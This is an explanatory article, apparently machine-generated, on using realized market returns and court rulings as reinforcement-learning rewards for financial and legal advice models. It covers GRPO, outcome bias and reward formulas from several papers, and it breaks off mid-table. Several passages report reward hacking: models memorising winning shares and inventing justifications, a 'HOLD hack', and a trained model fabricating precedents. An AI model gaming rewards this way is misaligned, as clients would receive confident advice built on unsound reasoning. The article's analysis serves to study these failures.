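# Realized Market Returns and Case Outcomes as Rewards for Financial and Legal Advice

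## What it means to reward advice by its outcome

Language models can give financial and legal advice, such as which shares to buy or whether a lawsuit is worth bringing. Developers can improve such a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. An outcome reward depends on what happened after the model gave its advice, not on how good the advice was at the time.

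Suppose a woman of 60 asks a model where to put her savings, and it recommends shares in a particular manufacturer. A year later the shares have returned 11% and the stock index 8%. The trainer gives the answer a reward of 3 points, which is the excess return, or the return of a pick minus the return of a benchmark over the same period. The year between the advice and the measurement of its result is the horizon. Now suppose a builder asks whether he would win a $100,000 claim for unpaid work, and the model says he would. The answer gets a reward of 1 if the court rules for him and 0 if he loses.

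Published set-ups are similar. In *Trading-R1* (2025), the model picks one of five actions, from strong sell to strong buy, and the reward depends on the share's excess return over a fixed horizon. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures the excess return after ten days. *JPO* (2026) and *LegalEvolver* (2026) compare the statute articles, charges and sentence that a model predicts with those in the actual criminal judgment.

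### Prediction, recommendation, decision and result

The reward in each of these cases is a single number at the end of a chain with four parts. The prediction is a statement about the world, such as that these shares will probably beat the index or that this claim has a 70% chance in court. The recommendation is a course of action for the client, and to make it the model also needs facts about the client. Advice is prudent if it suits the client's aims and capacity for loss, given what anyone could know at the time. If the builder's opponent offers $55,000 to settle, a large company in the builder's place can afford to refuse and take the 70% chance, but a sole trader with the same chance has good reason to accept if losing the case would mean bankruptcy.

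The client then makes a decision, which may not be the one the model recommended. The saver might buy half as many shares as the model suggested, or panic and sell them in March. The builder might settle on the morning of the trial. Other people also affect the result that follows. For example, a competitor might cut its prices, or the builder's lawyer might miss a deadline.

The client's decision affects the score differently in finance and law. A share price moves whether or not one small saver buys, so a trainer can compute the return on a recommendation that nobody followed. A court rules only on claims that somebody brings and nobody settles, so whether there is a ruling to score depends on what the client and the opponent decide. Lawyers call the way a case ends its disposition, which can be a win, a loss, a dismissal or a settlement. Some dispositions reveal very little about whether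 the claim was good.

Most experiments simplify the problem by leaving out the client. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) reward only the predicted probability of an event. A "strong buy" in *Trading-R1* is closer to a recommendation, but it is the same for a pensioner and a hedge fund. Sun and colleagues pair each day's market news with one of 15 "investment beliefs", such as dividend detective or blue-chip quality analyst, but these are styles of analysis and don't include a client's age, debts or need for cash. These experiments therefore mostly reward prediction, sometimes with a rough recommendation attached, so their results are weaker evidence about advice than they may seem.

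### Good advice and good results

Decision analysts have long distinguished the quality of a decision from the quality of its result. Ronald Howard, a pioneer of the field, told Stanford Engineering that nobody can judge a decision's quality from its result. The reason, according to Baron and Hershey (1988) in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, is that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. Rating the decision and the result as good or bad gives a table with four cells. The cell names come from the statistician Mark Otto's *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), and the examples here are invented.

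| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | Deserved win. Finance: a retired client holds a broad index fund and two years' spending in cash, and the market rises. Law: a client sues on a signed contract with clear records, and wins. | Bad beat. Finance: the same client holds the same fund and cash, and the market falls 20%. Law: the same client sues on the same contract, and loses because a key witness changes her story. |
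| Bad advice | Dumb luck. Finance: the retired client puts everything into one drug company before a trial result, and the shares double. Law: a client turns down a fair offer on a claim with a 10% chance, and wins. | Just deserts. Finance: the drug fails and the client loses most of her savings. Law: the client with the 10% claim loses, and pays the other side's costs. |

An outcome reward depends only on how the advice turned out. Recommending an index fund before the market falls scores lower than recommending a drug company whose stock happens to double, so training makes the drug-company answer more likely the next time a retired client asks. Otto thinks dumb luck, in which flawed reasoning leads to a good outcome, does the most damage because the reward comes before anyone notices the flaw.

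People also make the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose to perform a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The students knew the odds, yet they rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the students rated successful decisions 0.70 points higher on average than unsuccessful ones. The law judges human advisers mainly by their conduct, partly to avoid this mistake.

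Language models show something similar when they write notes to themselves. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models the record of a task in which an agent had used one of two tools, one clearly more reliable than the other. Each model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full reliability log before choosing a tool for the next run. After the better tool had failed by chance, the readers switched to the worse tool in 11.6% of runs, against 0.4% when their note was about something irrelevant. The effect was about 4 percentage points where the log stated that failures were independent of one another, and 18 where it did not. A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no such effect, although Nakayashiki warns that this figure is an upper bound and does not prove that lucky successes are harmless. A model reading a note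 can at least check it against the log, whereas the training procedure described below contains no comparable check.

Baron and Hershey themselves offer a good reply to these objections. A result can legitimately change an observer's beliefs when the observer does not know what the adviser knew, or when the observer can learn the odds from a sequence of similar decisions. Reinforcement learning is in the second situation because it uses thousands of cases, so a reward that is wrong about a single answer can still be right on average. The harder questions are how many cases that takes and whether the average is of the right quantity.

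### How training uses the score

Sun and colleagues, Turtel and colleagues, and *LegalEvolver* all train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematics problems, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" for training on answers that a program can check.

The model first answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, so that the answers differ. Each complete answer is a rollout. The training program scores every rollout and computes its advantage, which is how much better it scored than the model's average on that question:

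advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread, puts every question on a common scale. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits the size of each update, and many set-ups also penalize drifting from an earlier version of the model.

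Suppose the model answers the saver's question four times and names four different shares. After a year, the shares' excess returns average 2 points, with a standard deviation of 5.

| Rollout | Excess return (points) | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share A | +9 | +7 | +1.4 |
| Share B | +3 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Share C | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Share D | −5 | −7 | −1.4 |

Training discourages Share C even though it beat the index, because its return was below the average for the model's four answers. If all four returns had been 20 points lower, the advantages would be the same, so the least bad of four losing picks would be reinforced as strongly as a real winner. Sun and colleagues count this as a benefit because it removes the effect of general market movement and leaves the effect of choosing between shares.

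Every word in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if the model chose share A for a foolish reason and the choice was rewarded, training strengthens the reason along with the choice.

Court rulings give a coarser signal. If all four rollouts predict that the builder will win, they earn the same reward whatever the ruling, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a known limitation of GRPO. Suppose instead that three rollouts predict a win and one predicts a loss, that his true chance of winning is 70%, and that he loses. The rollout that predicted a loss gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the other three get about −0.6 each, so the update moves the model away from the better prediction. Sampling more rollouts does not average out the luck in the ruling, because they are all scored against the same one.

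*DeepSeekMath* uses groups of 64 rollouts per question, Sun and colleagues use eight, and Turtel and colleagues use four. Turtel and colleagues also skip the division by the standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division makes models overconfident when chance affects the outcome.

A program can score an answer to a mathematics problem at once, but it can't score a forecast of a real event until the outcome is known. The training system in *FutureWorld* (2026) therefore stores each rollout until the event has happened, then fills in the reward and updates the model.

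### Why trainers want outcomes

The first reason to reward advice by its outcome is cost. To grade advice by its quality, a developer would have to pay financial planners and litigators to read thousands of answers, whereas share prices and court rulings are already on record. Turtel and colleagues had a program write yes-or-no questions from news articles and a language model find the answers in later articles, so no human had to label anything. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model of moderate size, on 5,120 of these questions and tested it on 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Training lowered its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better). A model from the same family that is seven times larger scored 0.211.

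That is a solid result for forecasting. The paper lists court decisions among the outcomes that could be used in this way, but its own questions covered politics, economics and corporate actions, with horizons of days to several weeks, and none asked what a client should do. One outcome can also supply several labels. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same result to score forecasts that the model made on several dates before the event.

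Outcomes also don't depend on a rater's taste. The usual cheap substitute for an expert is another language model acting as judge. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists the biases that earlier work has documented in such judges: they favour the first answer, long answers, and answers from models in their own family. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), an AI judge gave its top rank to the advisory system whose decisions had the worst outcomes, apparently because that system was wordy, confident and quick to recommend intervention. The finding needs repeating with other judges, and the outcomes came from a reference calculation rather than real clients. Still, we would expect this kind of error when the judge is given only the text.

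Finally, persuasive wording cannot improve the outcome of a wrong answer, because the memo does not affect the share price and the court in a past case never read the model's prediction. DeepSeek-AI, the Chinese laboratory behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), avoided learned reward models when training on reasoning tasks for a related reason. It had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale training, meaning that the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task. It used fixed rules to check the final answer instead.

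Market returns do not offer the same protection against reward hacking as a mathematics answer key. Sun and colleagues argue that rewarding returns alone leads to another kind of reward hacking, in which the model memorises the shares that rose during the training period and invents justifications for them. The model cannot raise its reward by being persuasive, but it can still earn the reward with an explanation that makes no sense.

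Using outcomes as rewards causes several other problems. Luck can outweigh skill in any single return or ruling, so one score is poor evidence of the advice's quality. Some outcomes never reach the trainer because claims settle and failed companies drop out of price records. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Trading* that only 48 of 80 tested trading systems reported any control for such disappearances. Other outcomes arrive too late, since a lawsuit can last longer than the model that predicted its result stays in use. Markets and laws also change, so a pattern that earned high rewards in one period may mislead clients in the next. Finally, the reward measures returns or wins, but a client may need her money intact by spring, so the highest-scoring answer can be riskier than prudent advice to her would allow.

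## Rewards built from market returns

To turn daily prices into a reward, a trainer has to decide when to read the price, what to subtract from the return, how small a move must be to count as no move, and how many points "buy" earns compared with "hold". Each decision changes which answers the model learns to give, sometimes in ways the trainer did not intend.

### When to read the price, and what to compare it with

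The published systems use short horizons. *AlphaQuanter* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer buy, sell or hold for one share on one day. It scores the answer on the share's return over the following one to seven trading days, with more weight on the nearer days. It measures returns from the closing price on the day after the decision, since a client can't buy at a past price. *Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses 5 trading days, *Trade-R1* uses 10, and *Trading-R1* combines returns over 3, 7 and 15 days.

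*Trading-R1* targets a horizon of about a week, on the grounds that language models are too slow for high-frequency trading and lack the economic foresight that long-term investing needs. A short horizon also lets the trainer score many more separate periods per year. But the reward then measures something the client may not care about. The 60-year-old saver wants to know what to own for the next decade, and a good ten-year holding can be a bad one-week trade. *Trading-R1* acknowledges that companies with strong finances can still be poor short-term trades.

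Subtracting a benchmark stops the trainer from crediting the model with a general rise in the market, but it can also reward advice that loses the client money. If her share falls 10% while the index falls 15%, the excess return is +5 points and the "buy" answer earns a reward, although she would have done better to keep cash. Deng and colleagues subtract nothing, so in a strong year most "buy" answers earn a reward simply because the market rose.

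*FinSMART* (Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic, 2026) combines the two measures. Its model labels a news article positive, negative or neutral for the company. "Positive" counts as correct only if the share rose and beat a fund tracking the S&P 500 by more than 0.5 points. The share that fell 10% in a 15% slump would count as neutral. This seems closer to what a saver would want, but it discards some information, because the model is penalized for correctly labelling news as good for the company if the share falls with the market.

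### A formula with a neutral band, a cap and a cost

The most detailed formula is in *Trading-R1*. Strictly, it belongs to Trading-R0, the project's first version, and the final model uses a table instead. The formula starts from log returns, the natural logarithm of the end price divided by the start price, which have the convenience that they add up over successive periods:

excess return e = log return of the share − log return of the market

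The program turns the model's five possible answers into numbers: strong sell (−2), sell (−1), hold (0), buy (1) and strong buy (2). The reward is as follows, where x is the absolute value of e.

| Answer | What happened | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | x is within the neutral band δ | b × (1 − x/δ) |
| Hold | x is larger than δ | −b × γ × (x − δ)/(u − δ) |
| Any buy or sell | Right direction | b × (1 − gap/2) × m − κ |
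| Any buy or sell | Wrong direction | −b × γ × m − κ |

Here b is the largest possible reward, γ makes losses weigh more than gains, and κ is a trading cost. The quantity m is x/u, capped at 1, so the score stops growing once the move reaches size u. The gap compares the strength of the answer (1 or 2) with the strength the move warranted, which is 0, 1 or 2 depending on whether x passes two further thresholds. The program also keeps the final score between −γb and b. The last row follows the paper's verbal description, a penalty scaled by γ and m, and assumes the trading cost applies there too.

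The paper gives no values for these settings, so this example uses invented ones: b = 1, γ = 1.5, δ = 1%, u = 5%, κ = 0.05, and strength thresholds of 2% and 4%. The saver's manufacturer returned 11% and the index 8%. The log returns are 10.44% and 7.70%, so e is about +2.74% and m is 0.55. Because e falls between the two strength thresholds, the correct call was a plain "buy".

| Answer | Reward |
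|---|---|
| Strong buy | 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.05 = +0.22 |
| Buy | 1 × 0.55 − 0.05 = +0.50 |
| Hold | −1.5 × 1.74/4 = −0.65 |
| Sell or strong sell | −1.5 × 0.55 − 0.05 = −0.87 |

The neutral band keeps the model from reacting to small price movements. Without the penalty for holding outside the band, a model could earn reward at little risk by always answering "hold", which *Trading-R1* calls the "HOLD hack". The cost discourages trades with too little to gain.

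The cap prevents one freak price jump from dominating an update, which is a danger when GRPO compares only a handful of rollouts. But it also gives the same penalty to a share that trails the index by 5 points and one that trails it by 50, and those results are very different for a client whose retirement depends on the money.

Trading-R0 trained badly, swinging between satisfying the formatting rules and predicting returns by guesswork, and it sometimes produced nonsense under neat headings. *Trading-R1* attributes this to combining format and outcome scores in one reward, not to the market formula. That may well be right, but the paper reports no run with the market formula alone.

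### The final Trading-R1 table

For the final model, the team replaced the formula with labels. For each share and day, the program divides the 3-, 7- and 15-day returns by their recent volatility (how much they have varied), then averages the results with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. It ranks these averages and labels the top 15% "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", then 38% "hold", 12% "sell" and 3% "strong sell".

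These labels are relative to the share's own record, not to a market index. About 47% of days count as "buy" or better even for a share that lost money throughout, so a "buy" label means a good week by that share's standards. The text describes forward returns, but the printed algorithm computes the change over the days before the date. This may only be a slip in the pseudocode, but if it isn't, the reward is partly for describing past price changes.

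The reward depends on the model's answer (rows) and the label (columns):

| | Strong sell | Sell | Hold | Buy | Strong buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong sell** | 1.00 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −2.00 | −2.25 |
| **Sell** | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.75 | −1.50 | −2.00 |
| **Hold** | −1.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| **Buy** | −1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| **Strong buy** | −2.00 | −1.50 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

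*Trading-R1* says that the penalty for false optimism should be about 12% larger than the penalty for false pessimism, because markets fall faster than they rise. The printed table reverses this, with a penalty of 2.00 for a "strong buy" on a share that collapsed and 2.25 for a "strong sell" on one that soared. Swapping the table's rows and columns would fix the reversal but contradict what the paper says about the penalties for "hold".

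The orientation of the reward table affects which answer training favours when a model has learned nothing and gives the same answer every day. With the label frequencies above, always answering "buy" averages −0.06 per answer and always answering "hold" averages −0.33, so training pushes the model towards "buy". With rows and columns swapped, the averages are −0.19 and −0.18, so training barely favours either. Swapping the axes by mistake could therefore change whether the model tells a client with no good options to buy or to wait.

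### How likely a large move must be before "buy" beats "hold"

Deng and colleagues use a smaller table, in which a large move is a weighted return of more than 1.5% in either direction.

| What happened | Buy | Sell | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise | +1.0 | −1.0 | −0.75 |
| Large fall | −1.0 | +1.0 | −0.75 |
| No large move | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The penalty is 1.0 for being on the wrong side of a strong trend and 0.75 for sitting one out. Deng and colleagues present this difference as a nudge towards risk-aware behaviour, but it looks less cautious when the model cannot predict which way the price will go.

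Let q be the probability of a large move, and suppose that rises and falls are equally likely. In a large move, a "buy" earns +1 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages zero. If nothing much happens it scores −0.5. So:

- expected reward of "buy" = −0.5 × (1 − q)
- expected reward of "hold" = −0.75q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − 1.75q

A coin-flip "buy" and a "hold" have the same average score when q, the probability of a large move, is 2/3. Above that, "buy" scores better. At q = 80%, for example, "buy" averages −0.10 and "hold" −0.40. The client gains nothing on average from a coin-flip trade and pays a fee for it.

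If returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, q passes 2/3 once their standard deviation exceeds about 3.5%. That is not unusual for a volatile technology share, and the five shares in the experiment include Tesla and Nvidia. The incentive to trade without knowing the direction grows with the share's volatility. Some knowledge of direction lowers the threshold below 2/3. If a large move is upward with probability p, "buy" wins once q exceeds 1.5 ÷ (1.25 + 2p), which is 57% when p is 70%.

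The same calculation gives an even lower threshold for the rewards used by Iacovides and colleagues. They award +2.0 for the right direction, −1.5 for the opposite direction and only +0.1 for a correct "neutral", and deduct 1.0 for any other mistake. When up and down are equally likely, answering "positive" therefore beats "neutral" once q exceeds about 47%. They chose these values to stop the model from defaulting to "neutral" whenever the market feedback was confusing. That is a sensible aim for a sentiment classifier that feeds a larger trading system, but it would be a strange way to train an adviser, because "I see no reason to act" is often the right advice.

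The threshold also has a large effect. When Deng and colleagues raised it from 1.5% to 2.0%, the annualized return in their test fell from 34.9% to 21.3%, but the worst drawdown (the fall of a portfolio from its highest value so far) shrank from 24.9% to 9.2%. With a threshold of 1.0%, the return was 20.2% and the drawdown 32.7%. They chose 1.5%, which gave the highest return of the three, but a retired client might well prefer the smaller drawdown at 2.0%.

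### Scoring through a portfolio, or on the day of the news

Jiang and colleagues don't ask their model to pick shares at all. It reads a description of current prices and news, then chooses up to ten factors from a list of 40. A factor is a formula that gives every share a number, such as how fast its price has risen lately. A fixed linear model turns the chosen factors into a predicted return for each share:

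predicted return = constant + sum of (coefficient × factor value)

The program buys equal amounts of the ten shares with the highest predictions and holds them for five days. The reward is the portfolio's return minus the benchmark's, in percentage points and after fees, less a penalty if another language model rates the reasoning as incoherent. The reward has no neutral band or cap.

Jiang and colleagues fitted the coefficients on data from 2020 to 2023 and then froze them, which keeps the scoring rule stable while the model learns and allows results to be traced to particular factors. Using ten shares also gives a steadier result than using one. But the model gets credit only for judgments that the old coefficients can express. Suppose it correctly predicts that fast-rising shares will keep rising this month. If that factor had a negative coefficient in 2020–2023, choosing it makes the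 program favour the slowest-rising shares, so the model gets a low score for a correct judgment.

Subtracting the benchmark return has little effect on training here, because GRPO already removes whatever all the day's rollouts have in common. It affects training only through the reasoning penalty, which is proportional to the size of the excess return. But in a reward table with thresholds, subtracting the market return can turn a "large rise" into "no large move" and change which answer scores highest.

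Iacovides and colleagues face a different problem, because most of what moves a share price has nothing to do with any one article. They therefore score each label on the share's return on the day of publication, when the article's effect should be easiest to see. They say this is meant to give a cleaner training signal, not to simulate trading.

Using a stock's return on the day an article is published as the reward is a reasonable but risky tradeoff. Part of the day's move may have happened before the article appeared, and some articles are written only because the price moved. A model that reads "shares jumped this morning" can score well by repeating it, but an investor who buys that afternoon can't profit from the morning's jump. A fair test therefore has to use returns from after publication, ideally from the next day.

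### What the backtests found

All of these systems report good results in backtests, which replay a strategy on past prices.

| System | Test period | Assets | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trading-R1* | June–August 2024 | Five shares and one index fund | Other language models | Highest return on three of six, second on the rest |
| Deng and colleagues | January–June 2025 | Five shares | Buying and holding the same shares | 34.9% a year against 12.9% |
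| Jiang and colleagues | 2025 | Ten-share portfolios from the S&P 500 and from the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies | Buy-and-hold | 47.9% against 19.3% (S&P 500); 40.6% against 22.2% (CSI 300) |

Iacovides and colleagues used news about S&P 500 companies from February 2015 to June 2021. They report cumulative trading returns 220% higher than the best competing method.

The comparison in *Trading-R1* is the weakest of these because it has no buy-and-hold figure. Beating GPT-4.1 over one summer doesn't show that a client would have gained from trading. The training data also continue to May 2025, so the model learned from events after the three test months, even though the team held those months out.

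The results in *AlphaQuanter* look less impressive after adjusting for risk. The larger of the two trained models had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.65, compared with 0.57 for buy-and-hold. The smaller model earned 23.0% a year, but its ratio of 0.43 was lower than that of buy-and-hold.

Jiang and colleagues are the most careful about their own numbers. Removing the reinforcement learning cut the S&P 500 return to 12.9%, so training on market returns seemed to matter. But they tested on only one year, and under two of their three statistical settings the confidence interval for the S&P 500 return just reaches zero. They also show that returns depended heavily on the trading rules. Holding only two or three stocks instead of ten would have raised the S&P 500 return to 176%, while replacing the whole portfolio every day lost money with seven or more stocks,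 because of fees.

### More accurate and still losing money

In *The Losing Winner*, a small model trained to classify the next day's Bitcoin market became more accurate but still lost money trading on its predictions.

Accuracy counts how often a call is right, whereas profit also depends on how much each call gains or loses. If a correct call gains G, a wrong one loses L and each trade costs k, the share of correct calls needed to break even is:

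(L + k) ÷ (G + L)

With gains and losses of 1% and a cost of 0.2% per trade, the trader must be right 60% of the time to break even. If losses are 2% because markets fall faster than they rise, the trader must be right 73% of the time. A model whose accuracy improves from 52% to 58% has learned something real but still loses money in both cases.

*Trading-R1* reports several test results in which a model's return did not match how often it got the direction right. On Amazon shares, Llama 3.3 got the direction right in 58.6% of its trades but lost 0.9%. On Meta, o3-mini was right 73.1% of the time and made 2.1%, while the Trading-R1 model was right only half the time and made 5.1%. Each result covers one company's shares over three months, so these are weak evidence of which model is better, but they show that accuracy and return are only loosely connected.

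Rewards that give fixed points per answer are prone to this problem. Suppose a model trained on the table in *AlphaQuanter* says "buy" ten times, and a client puts $1,000 into each pick. Nine shares rise 2% and one falls 30%. The model receives nine rewards of +1 and one of −1, for a total of +8, while the client gains $180 on the nine shares and loses $300 on the other, a net loss of $120.

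## Rewards built from court rulings

A share price is already a number, but a trainer has to decide which part of a court ruling to score. The simplest reward is 1 for naming the winner and 0 otherwise, but this doesn't reflect how much the winner got. If a builder claims $100,000 and the court awards him $5,000, he has won, but his lawyer's bill may be larger than the award. A reward based on the sum awarded is closer to what he cares about.

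A trainer can also base the reward on the disposition, which includes settlements, or on the charge and sentence in a criminal case. When several judges hear a case together, a program can score each judge's vote separately.

### Charges, statutes and sentences in China

*JPO*, short for Juris Policy Optimization, is a training method for Chinese criminal cases from researchers at Tencent, Peking University and elsewhere. The model reads the facts of a case and writes its answer in four steps: the relevant facts, the statute articles that apply, the charge and the sentence. The reward has three parts:

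total reward = 0.75 × legal accuracy + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency

Legal accuracy combines a check on the answer's format with three comparisons against the actual judgment. Suppose the court convicted a man under the theft article and sentenced him to 12 months. The model cites the theft and fraud articles, names the charge as theft and predicts 15 months.

| Part | Rule | Score |
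|---|---|---|
| Articles | share of cited articles that are right × share of right articles that the model cited | 1/2 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Charge | the same rule, applied to charges | 1 × 1 = 1.00 |
| Sentence | exp(−3 × error ÷ actual sentence) | exp(−3 × 3/12) = 0.47 |

A trainer could apply the sentence formula to the builder's damages, but would need a separate rule for cases the builder loses, because the formula divides by the actual amount, which would be zero.

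The structure score depends on whether all four steps are present and long enough. The consistency score averages three checks: whether the facts make the cited articles likely, whether those articles govern the charge, and whether the sentence is typical for that charge. The program bases these checks on patterns in the training cases, so a quarter of the total reward does not depend on what the court decided in this case. This may help when a judge passes an unusually harsh sentence, because the consistency score still favours the usual one. Removing the consistency score made the model's predictions of actual sentences worse, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The drawback is that the score penalizes correct predictions in exceptional cases.

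The sentence formula can also discourage predicting the average when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that half of all defendants in a certain position get 6 months and half get 24. Always predicting 6 months earns 0.55 on average and always predicting 24 earns 0.50, but predicting the average, 15 months, earns only 0.17. Training therefore pushes the model to name one of the two sentences, preferably the shorter, whereas a good defence lawyer would tell the client about both.

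JPO also varies the advantage within a rollout instead of giving every word the same one. Words in a step with a high consistency score get more credit when the rollout does well and less blame when it does badly. A sound choice of statute is therefore penalized less for a wrong sentence later in the same answer.

Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to imitate about 240,000 worked answers, with reasoning written by a larger model. The larger model had access to the court's decision when it wrote them, so some of the reasoning may justify the decision after the fact. The reinforcement learning then uses 9,691 cases. These are the results for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 20,396 test cases. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model gives wrong labels or misses right ones.

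| Training | Articles (F1) | Charges (F1) | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.295 |
| Imitation, then a standard method (PPO) | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.454 |
| Imitation, then JPO | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 |

If every prediction were off by the same proportion, a sentence score of 0.536 would mean an error of about 21%, and 0.391 an error of about 31%. The gain is large for a model of this size, but it mostly brings it up to the level of large models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.924, 0.908 and 0.512 without training on these cases.

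Three legal experts also rated the reasoning in 800 test cases without knowing which system had written it. Their ratings correlated with the automatic consistency scores at 0.64 to 0.72, so the scores partly reflect what lawyers consider good reasoning. The weakest link was between charge and sentence, where mitigating circumstances matter most.

*LegalEvolver* shows a smaller gain from outcome rewards. Its model searches statutes, precedents and sentencing guidelines before it answers. On 1,000 older cases, chosen so that rare charges counted as much as common ones, the model trained by imitation alone got 76.6% of charges and 20.0% of prison terms right. Adding GRPO with outcome rewards raised these to 78.2% and 21.2%. The full method, which also scores each search query, reached 79.4% and 22.1%. In both projects, the sentence is much harder to predict than the charge, and it is probably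 what a defendant most wants to know.

### A second model as the source of the reward

In *ReGal*, Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether India's Supreme Court had accepted or rejected an appeal, and to explain why. They trained a second, smaller language model, InLegalBERT, to judge whether the predicted verdict was correct, and used its judgment as a reward of 1 or 0 instead of comparing the prediction with the ruling directly. The main model, Llama-2-7B, first learned by imitation from 12,178 judgments. It then trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO that also limits the size of each update.

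The reinforcement learning made the model worse. Nigam and colleagues compared its output with human-written explanations using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. The model scored 0.50 after imitation and 0.19 after PPO, lower than the original model's 0.32. In a second comparison in the paper, the drop was smaller, from 0.42 to 0.30. After PPO, the model also invented precedents and facts more often. In one case it claimed that the court had upheld the appellant's right to privacy, a finding that does not appear in the judgment.

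ROUGE-1 measures wording, so these scores don't show whether the verdicts became more or less accurate. Still, it is unsurprising that the explanations collapse when the reward depends only on the verdict, since a rollout with the right verdict and an invented precedent receives the full reward.

Using a second model as the judge adds another source of error. When Nigam and colleagues replaced their judge with a version they had not trained on this task, the results got even worse. They list the reward model as one of several possible causes, along with poorly chosen training settings. A simpler possible cause is a sign error. The paper says to minimize its training formula, which would make rewarded answers less likely. This is probably a slip in the write-up, because the standard method maximizes the same quantity. Either way, one short training run is weak evidence against outcome rewards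 in law.

### Classifying decided cases and forecasting open ones

JPO's model predicts a judgment's outcome from the facts section of that judgment, and ReGal's model takes the judgment document as input. A client asking for advice cannot supply either.

Suppose the builder says he finished the work and the homeowner says the builder walked out halfway. Nobody knows before the trial whom the judge will believe, but the judgment might later read: "The claimant completed the work in May and the defendant accepted it." A model that predicts a win for the builder from this sentence is not forecasting, because the judge has already settled the disputed point. Judges also tend to include the facts that support their decision and leave out those that turned out not to matter.

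Medvedeva and McBride criticised this practice in *Legal judgment prediction* (2023). *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the point that many studies use information available only with the decision. A high score in such a study overstates how well the model would advise someone whose case is still open. This is a form of look-ahead leakage, the use of information from after the decision date in a test on past data.

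If the wording of the facts section reveals the result, the model learns to earn its reward by detecting that wording. That skill is useless when the builder describes the dispute in his own words.

A reward based on past judgments can still teach classification, the real legal skill of matching agreed facts to the right statute. But many clients need to know whether a court will accept their version of the facts, and a model that starts from the court's own version gets no practice at predicting that.

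### Forecasts from the record as it stood

Lera and colleagues tested forecasting directly, using 102,721 civil lawsuits from 12 US states, with 835,190 documents in total. The suits were filed in state and federal courts between 1996 and 2022. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases, won 22% and settled 34%.

A language model extracted facts from each document, such as the type of claim, the parties and the state of any motions. A set of decision trees then estimated the probability of a win, a loss and a settlement, with a new forecast for each document filed.

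Lera and colleagues took three precautions against leakage. They removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They compared each case only with cases that had ended before it began. They trained on the earliest 80% of cases and tested on the latest 20%.

The outcome the program rated most probable was the actual one for 61% of test documents. Always answering "settlement" would have been right for 45%. JPO's model scored far higher, even though it chose among 192 criminal charges and this program chose among three outcomes. The two studies cover different legal systems and kinds of case, so the gap has several causes, but one is probably the use of facts written up by the court.

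When the program gave an outcome more than a 90% probability, it was right 97% of the time for plaintiff wins and 95% of the time for plaintiff losses. But only about one document in twenty received such a confident forecast. In the middle of the probability range, about half the forecasts were right.

The most useful information was how similar earlier cases had ended. Knowing the judge and the law firms added little beyond that. All the extra detail about facts, judges and lawyers raised accuracy only from 58% to 61%, and did not improve it for the hardest cases. Injury and other tort claims were the easiest to predict, while business, property and intellectual-property disputes were among the hardest. Accuracy fell to 54% when the program was trained on some states and tested on others, so an adviser trained on one state's courts may be less reliable for clients in another.

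One might expect forecasts to become more certain as evidence and arguments accumulate. Lera and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy:

entropy = −(sum over the three outcomes of probability × log of probability)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. Average entropy rose from 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest, so later forecasts seemed less certain. This happened because easy cases end early, and only the hard ones still produce documents years later. Among cases of the same length, entropy stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 from the first filing to the last. The typical forecast was therefore slightly less certain than one of 70%, 20% and 10%, which has an entropy of 0.80.

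### How noisy one ruling is as a reward

If a language model forecast as well as this program and always named the most probable outcome, a simple right-or-wrong reward would give it 0 on 39% of documents, even though it gave the best answer it could each time. Suppose the builder's case has a 60% chance of settling, a 25% chance of a loss and a 15% chance of a win. Two of the model's four rollouts predict a settlement and two predict a loss.

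| What happens | Chance | Effect of GRPO |
|---|---|---|
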